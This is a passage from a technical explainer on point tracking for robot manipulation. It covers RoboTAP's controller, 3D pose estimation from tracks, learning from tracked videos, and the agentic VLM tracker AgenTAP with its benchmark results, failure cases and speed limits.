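RoboTAP has some protection against bad tracks. At each moment, it uses only the 30% of active points that TAPIR is most confident about, so it can lose many of its 128 points and still reach the target. AJ averages over all points, so a tracker with a mediocre AJ could work well in RoboTAP if its confidence scores were reliable, but high confidence about the wrong tomato would cause errors even with a high AJ.

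The controller can matter as much as the tracker. In a simulated test with 480 movements, the full system reached the final position in 83.8% of cases. A version without the step that deals with the midpoint first succeeded in 74.6% of cases, and another version without a correction for noisy tracks succeeded in 61.3%. Without that correction, noisy tracks tend to make the controller back the camera away from the object. Every version used TAPIR as its tracker, so the differences came entirely from how the controller used the tracks.

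### From image positions to positions in space

RoboTAP never calculates where an object is in the room. Many other systems need this, or need the gripper's pose in metres so that software can work out the joint angles. A 2D track gives only the direction of a point from the camera. With the point's depth Z as well, a program can reverse the projection used to make simulated tracks:

$$X = (u - 128)\,\frac{Z}{f}, \qquad Y = (v - 128)\,\frac{Z}{f}$$

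As in the mug example, u and v are in pixels and f is the focal length.

This step can turn a small tracking error into a large position error. If a track slips two pixels past the edge of a gripper, the depth at that pixel may belong to a bench 30 centimetres behind the gripper. The track would still count as correct at TAP-Vid's two-pixel threshold, but the calculated 3D position would be 30 centimetres wrong.

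Using several points helps. In *TCP4D*, the researchers built a comparison system that follows 16 points on the gripper with CoTracker3 and adds depth estimated by another model. In each frame, its rigid fit chooses the rotation R and shift t that minimize the total squared error:

$$\min_{R,\,t} \sum_i \left\lVert R\,m_i + t - q_i \right\rVert^2$$

Here m is a point's known position on the model and q is its estimated position in space. The researchers used a robust version of this fit, which limits the effect of a few bad points. They then added a fixed offset to get the tool centre point, the spot between the fingers where the gripper acts. This spot is often in empty air, so a point tracker can't follow it directly.

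Their own model, TCP4D, skips these steps and predicts the pose of the tool centre point from the video. They also tested four trackers that estimate 3D positions directly, with the same kind of fit. In the table, a usable result means the system produced a pose for every required frame in a short stretch of video. It doesn't mean a robot completed a task.

| Method | DROID: position error (mm) | DROID: usable results (%) | RoboLab: position error (mm) | RoboLab: usable results (%) |
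|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTracker3 with estimated depth | 70.4 | 63.2 | 85.1 | 75.4 |
| Four 3D point trackers | 84.6 to 96.7 | 56.1 to 79.6 | 70.9 to 106.5 | 74.6 to 96.3 |
| TCP4D | 7.6 | 100 | 16.1 | 100 |

The CoTracker3 system had an error of 7 centimetres, far too large for guiding a pipette, even though it got fresh, correct starting points every nine frames. This doesn't show that CoTracker3's 2D tracks were poor, because the error also depends on the estimated depths. On DROID, those depths were wrong by 22 centimetres on average, even after the researchers rescaled each frame to match the true depths. A slightly better 2D tracker would probably have made little difference, but a robot with a good depth camera could do much better with the same tracks.

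TCP4D also had an advantage on DROID because it had trained on other videos from that dataset. It had not trained on RoboLab, where its error doubled but was still less than a quarter of the best alternative's.

Tracking directly in 3D removes the separate depth step but doesn't guarantee a more accurate pose. In the table, all four 3D trackers had larger position errors on DROID than CoTracker3 with estimated depth. The four did not include TrackEverything, the 3D tracker that Harley released in September 2026. Its ability to handle long videos might help with objects that leave the view and return, but a robot would still need accurate distances.

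### Learning from tracks

Tracks can also help robots learn from videos of people. A human hand and a gripper move differently, but a mug should follow much the same path whichever holds it. A recording of the mug's movement is therefore useful to a robot even though it contains no robot commands.

3PoinTr, a system from 2026, uses this idea in two stages. It first learns from human videos how the points in a scene should move during a task. The people in these videos act naturally instead of imitating a robot. The system then learns from only 20 robot demonstrations how to turn the predicted tracks into robot actions. On real tasks, its average success rate was 25.0 percentage points higher than that of the strongest alternatives, which included methods that copy demonstrations directly and methods that first learn from video. In simulation, the gain was 29.6 percentage points.

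These gains are large, but they come from comparing whole systems, so they don't show how much depends on the accuracy of the tracks. *Learning the 4D World through Point Trajectory Forecasting* (2026) isolates the value of tracks better. It presents a model that learns to predict both robot actions and the future 3D paths of points, and compares it with a version that had no training on points. The full model did better in simulation and on a real Franka arm, where it attempted three pick-and-place tasks 24 times each. One success changes a task's score by about 4 percentage points, so the consistent advantage across tests is more convincing than any one result.

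MolmoMotion, which Ai2 released in June 2026, applies the idea on a larger scale. Ai2 annotated 1.16 million videos with 3D tracks of points on objects and with descriptions of the actions. The model learned from these videos to forecast how an object's points will move, given an instruction. In Ai2's tests on human-checked videos covering 111 object categories and 61 types of motion, MolmoMotion clearly outperformed existing methods. Ai2 also found that the forecasting training helped robots learn manipulation more efficiently and generalize better.

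Tracking errors have different effects in training data than in live control. If a tracker loses a pipette tip while a robot is working, the robot may fail at once. If it loses the tip in one of a million training videos, a filter may remove the track, or the model may have enough good examples to outweigh it. The tracker also doesn't have to run in real time, so developers can use a slow one that looks at later frames. But errors that recur in many videos are more serious. If tracks regularly slip from objects to fingers, a model could learn that objects move with the hand even after it lets go.

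### When a few AJ points matter

The same gain in AJ can affect a robot in quite different ways. Suppose a tracker gets every visibility label right and places half of the visible points within one pixel. It could gain about 2 AJ by bringing another 10% of the visible points from just outside one pixel to within it. A tracker with an AJ of 64 and the same score at all five thresholds could also gain about 2 AJ by finding points it had lost completely, even if they made up only 1.5% of all visible points.

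The first improvement matters mainly for precise work. With RoboTAP's assumed field of view and a camera 20 centimetres away, one scoring pixel covers about 1.6 millimetres vertically and 2.1 horizontally. To put a pipette tip into an opening 10 millimetres wide, the robot has to be within 5 millimetres of the centre, so an error of two scoring pixels would be acceptable but four would be too many. Either error would probably be acceptable for placing an apple. If the camera is a metre away, even one scoring pixel covers 8 to 10 millimetres, so the robot could miss the opening even if the tracker met the strictest threshold.

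The second improvement could help with almost any task, but its value depends on which points the tracker no longer loses, and when. A system that follows 128 points may gain little from keeping a few more, while one that relies on the pipette tip alone could fail whenever the tracker loses it. Losing the tip while the arm is crossing the room may be harmless if the tracker finds it again before the tip reaches the tube.

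These arguments are based on how the systems work, and testing them directly would take many trials. If a better tracker raised a robot's success rate from 80% to 85%, researchers would need about 900 attempts with each tracker to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Detecting an increase from 80% to 95% would take only about 70 attempts each. An easier first step would be to record video from the robot's camera during ordinary pipette work, run CoWTracker and RoboTracker-Warp on the recordings, and count how often each one loses the tip in the last few centimetres before the tube.

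## AgenTAP: tracking points with a general-purpose model

Ai2's extra training raised a good tracker's score by about 2 AJ. On 26 November 2026, three days after the RoboTrack release, Xuweiyi Chen, Jin Yao and colleagues published a different approach in *Tracking Any Point with Agentic Visual Reasoning*. Their system, AgenTAP, uses a general-purpose vision-language model (VLM) with no special training for tracking. With the strongest VLM, it scored higher than every specialized tracker they tested, including AllTracker, whose lead author, Adam Harley, also co-wrote the AgenTAP paper.

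### How AgenTAP finds a point

Most VLMs give a position by writing coordinates as text or by producing tokens that stand for ranges of coordinates, which Ai2's *MolmoPoint* (2026) calls fairly unnatural. The positions tend to be roughly right. Given two frames and no tools, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra placed 87.1% of visible points within 16 pixels of their true positions, but only 23.8% within one pixel.

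AgenTAP lets the VLM inspect the images before it answers. Each query has a source frame with a marked point and a target frame in which the VLM must find the same point or label it hidden. The VLM works in four steps:

1. It looks at no more than two overview images and records a first guess.
2. If it guessed that the point is visible, it sees where two specialized models put the point. One is AllTracker and the other is RoMa v2, which matches points between two images. This step is optional.
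3. It examines up to five more views. It can zoom in, raise the contrast, compare the area around the marked point with the area around a candidate, or search for a similar patch. If it has the full video, it can also look at frames in between.
4. It gives a position or labels the point hidden. It is free to reject every proposal.

Another tool in the third step helps with points on plain surfaces. The VLM picks landmarks that it can recognize in both frames, and the tool calculates how the surface between them has shifted, turned or stretched. Suppose the query point is at (120, 110) on a blank part of a tube rack, near three screws. The screws are at (100, 100), (140, 100) and (100, 140) in the source frame, and at (200, 80), (220, 90) and (190, 100) in the target frame. The point lies halfway along the line from the first screw to the second, plus a quarter of the way from the first to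 the third, so its new position is:

$$(200, 80) + \tfrac{1}{2}(20, 10) + \tfrac{1}{4}(-10, 20) = (207.5,\ 90)$$

This works only if the landmarks and the point move together. A screw on the gripper would give the wrong answer.

In one of the paper's examples, the point was on a plate behind a doughnut. RoMa v2 put it on the table, and AllTracker labelled it hidden. GPT-6 Astra looked at two frames in between, matched four landmarks on the plate's rim and gave a position 1.5 pixels from the dataset's label.

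Letting the VLM choose what to inspect seems to improve its tracking. With two frames and no tools, GPT-6 Astra scored 43.2 AJ. It scored 43.0 with a fixed set of close-ups and 51.0 when it could choose its own views. Adding the proposals raised the score to 54.9, and using the full video raised it to 58.5.

### The test

Chen and colleagues built a test called TrackingBench from existing point-tracking datasets. It has 2,000 queries from 272 real clips in six domains: everyday activities, robotic manipulation, sports and performances, driving, animals and nature, and biomedical scenes. The point is visible in the target frame in 1,579 queries and hidden in the other 421, so a system that always predicted "visible" would have an occlusion accuracy of 79.0.

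The researchers measure position with APD, a score that uses the same five distances as δavg but also requires the system to label the point visible. In the earlier pipette example, the visible frame that the tracker labelled hidden would not count as a success at 16 pixels, so the tracker would score 55.0 instead of 57.5.

A VLM may have seen public test videos during training. To check for this, the researchers filmed 15 new videos, kept them private and labelled 1,814 queries. Two people labelled each target frame independently, and a third settled disagreements. The models' ranking closely matched that on TrackingBench, and nine of the eleven models did better on the new videos. This is good evidence that leaked data didn't inflate the scores, but the test covered only models answering without tools, and the new videos show animals and human activities rather than robots.

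Some of the public labels are wrong. Reviewers checked 81 queries that an earlier agent had missed by at least 16 pixels. They judged 19 of the labels wrong and couldn't settle another 30 from the two frames. They didn't review the specialized trackers' misses in the same way, so it is hard to know whether label errors hurt AgenTAP's results more than theirs.

### Results on robot video

All the systems in this table had the full video. High-resolution AllTracker is AllTracker run on larger images, and Inkling 2 Small is a VLM with public weights.

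| System | Manipulation: AJ | Manipulation: APD | Manipulation: OA | All domains: AJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTAP with GPT-6 Astra | 60.2 | 78.7 | 86.1 | 58.5 |
| AllTracker, high resolution | 57.6 | 71.7 | 79.5 | 56.1 |
| AllTracker | 57.4 | 74.2 | 82.8 | 53.3 |
| CoTracker3 | 51.1 | 68.9 | 80.1 | 49.4 |
| BootsTAPIR | 49.8 | 62.8 | 76.2 | 47.8 |
| AgenTAP with Inkling 2 Small | 48.9 | 72.7 | 78.5 | 48.5 |

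On robotic manipulation, AgenTAP with GPT-6 Astra scored 2.6 AJ higher than the better version of AllTracker. With Inkling 2 Small, it scored more than 8 AJ lower than both versions, so its performance depends heavily on the VLM.

AgenTAP's score comes partly from AllTracker, because GPT-6 Astra had access to high-resolution AllTracker's proposals. Across all six domains, AgenTAP and AllTracker both labelled the point visible in 1,445 queries, and their positions were within one pixel of each other in 1,388 of these. GPT-6 Astra improved on AllTracker mainly by correcting visibility labels. The two systems disagreed about visibility in 270 queries, and AgenTAP was right in 215 of them, most of which were visible points that AllTracker had labelled hidden.

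Some of this advantage may come from the threshold used for AllTracker, which labels a point visible only when its combined visibility and confidence score is at least 0.6. A lower threshold would correctly label more of the visible points, but it would also mislabel more hidden points as visible.

The version with two frames and no proposals is a fairer test of the VLM on its own. It scored 51.0 AJ, above high-resolution AllTracker's 47.9 with the same two frames but below the 56.1 that AllTracker reached with the full video. The paper reports no full-video result for AgenTAP without proposals. The results therefore show that a VLM and a tracker together can beat the tracker alone, and that a VLM alone can beat the tracker when both have only two frames.

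### Why the scores can't be compared with RoboTrack-Bench

CoWTracker scored 63.9 AJ on RoboTrack-Bench, and AgenTAP scored 60.2 on TrackingBench's robotic manipulation queries. These scores aren't directly comparable because the tests differ. AllTracker scored about 62.5 on the first and 57.4 on the second.

Park explains that RoboTrack-Bench follows each point from the first frame where it is visible to the end of the clip. TrackingBench uses selected pairs of frames, which the researchers balanced for movement, visibility and the time between frames. A system that handles long gaps well could gain more from one test than the other, so adding AllTracker's 5-point difference to AgenTAP's score wouldn't make that score comparable.

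The averages also differ, because RoboTrack-Bench averages over clips while TrackingBench pools all the queries. Suppose one clip has 40 visible points, all correctly placed, and another has 10, 5 of them correctly placed. If the tracker labels all 50 points visible, the two clips have Jaccard scores of 100 and 33.3. Averaging over clips gives 66.7, while pooling gives 45/55, or 81.8.

The clips come from different collections, though some overlap is possible. Chen and colleagues drew TrackingBench from a larger pool that includes 27 clips from RoboTrack Real v3, the similarly named dataset in Claru's catalogue. Neither source lists where its footage came from. The dataset's creators mark its labels as unreviewed, which is another reason for caution about small differences on robot video.

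The researchers didn't test CoWTracker, RoboTracker or RoboTracker-Warp. CoWTracker beat AllTracker by about 1.4 AJ on RoboTrack-Bench, and Ai2's training added an average of 2.1. If both gains carried over to TrackingBench, RoboTracker-Warp would score about the same as AgenTAP on manipulation. But AgenTAP could use RoboTracker-Warp's positions as proposals, which might raise its score.

### Points that disappear and return

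AgenTAP's clearest advantage is in finding points again. Demler and colleagues had found this task especially hard for existing trackers and concluded that the field needed new modelling approaches.

In TrackingBench, 456 of the visible points had been hidden at some time between the two frames. AgenTAP scored 57.7 AJ on these, compared with 52.1 for high-resolution AllTracker. AllTracker wrongly labelled 124 of them as hidden, while AgenTAP did so for 38.

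The gap was much larger in a test of longer absences. Chen and colleagues used first-person videos in which a person or a rigid object left the view for at least three seconds. Two annotators labelled the points after they reappeared, which gave 582 point-frame pairs. The table shows APD, and the first row gives the score for each annotator's labels against the other's.

| | All points | On people and moved objects | On static objects |
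|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 79.3 | 77.8 | 82.7 |
| AgenTAP with GPT-6 Astra | 76.9 | 73.6 | 84.7 |
| AgenTAP with Inkling 2 Small | 59.7 | 51.9 | 77.5 |
| AllTracker | 40.1 | 23.2 | 78.6 |
| BootsTAPIR | 39.4 | 23.6 | 75.4 |

AllTracker did nearly as well as humans on static objects but lost most points on people and moved objects. This may be because it works on 16 frames at a time, while a three-second gap lasts 30 frames at the 10 frames per second the researchers used for these videos. A VLM can directly compare the frames before and after the gap, and it can recognize an object even if the object comes back somewhere else.

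The difference is too large to dismiss as chance, although the 582 pairs come from only 49 returns. It is less certain how much it would help a robot, because the videos show people and the researchers left out deformable and transparent objects. A gripper may also hide a point for only a few frames, which is much easier for a tracker to handle.

### Where it still fails

A specialized tracker can be more precise when a point stays in view. High-resolution AllTracker placed 49.3% of continuously visible points within one pixel, compared with 46.8% for AgenTAP with two frames. AllTracker had the advantage of the full video, but a robot would normally have that too.

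AgenTAP can also choose the wrong one of two similar parts. In a RoboTAP clip, the query point was on one finger of a gripper, but GPT-6 Astra placed it 29 pixels away, on the other finger. The point was visible in every frame between the query frame and the prediction, and the model had inspected several views. Zooming in doesn't help much when both fingers look the same up close. This is a serious weakness for manipulation because many grippers have matching fingers, and a robot that confuses them could misjudge how the gripper is turned.

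The checking also doesn't reliably correct a wrong first position. In the two-frame test, GPT-6 Astra's first position and every proposal it saw were wrong for 226 visible points, and it corrected only 32 of them.

GPT-6 Astra is also weak on simulated video. Without tools, it had an APD of 48.1, compared with 68.2 for AllTracker with the same two frames. Trackers have an advantage because they train on simulated video. A developer who wanted to check a tracker on footage like RoboTrack-15M's would probably do better with AllTracker.

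### Too slow to guide a robot, but useful for labelling

With the full video, AgenTAP typically takes 44 seconds to find one point in one frame, and it reads an average of 153,000 tokens to do so. RoboTAP's controller updates the robot's movement ten times a second, so it would need to make 440 updates in that time. AgenTAP is therefore far too slow to guide a moving arm. A robot could perhaps stop and use it to find a pipette tip after a long interruption, while a faster tracker handled the rest of the task. Chen and colleagues suggest training a smaller model to copy AgenTAP's answers, which could make real-time tracking possible, but they haven't tried it.

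Even for recorded video, tracking every point in RoboTrack-Bench this way would take about 47 days. The benchmark has 2,522 tracks in clips that average 223 frames, or roughly 560,000 positions, and the researchers answered about 500 queries an hour with eight sessions running in parallel. More parallel sessions would shorten the wait but not reduce the computing. Asking about 16 points in one session would reduce both, and in tests with another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, it cut the tokens per query by 56% to 70% with similar accuracy.

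The researchers used AgenTAP more selectively to make EgoTAP-4D, their 297-hour set of first-person videos with automatic 3D tracks. They calculated the tracks of static surfaces from the scene's geometry and used AllTracker for moving objects in view. They used AgenTAP only when an object came back into view after at least three seconds, to find ten points on it. They then rejected positions that fell on a different object, on a hand or where the depth was invalid, and used AllTracker to check for conflicts in a second frame. Of 70,570 points, 23,072 passed these checks.

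To test the labels, the researchers trained D4RT, a model that tracks points in 3D, for the same number of steps with and without EgoTAP-4D. The added data raised average AJ over four test sets from 39.7 to 41.8, and AJ on DROID's robot videos from 31.3 to 33.6. The DROID test uses only points on the robot, so it doesn't show whether tracking of the handled objects improved. The researchers also didn't train a version without AgenTAP's reconnected tracks, so the gain may have come mostly from the geometry and AllTracker labels.
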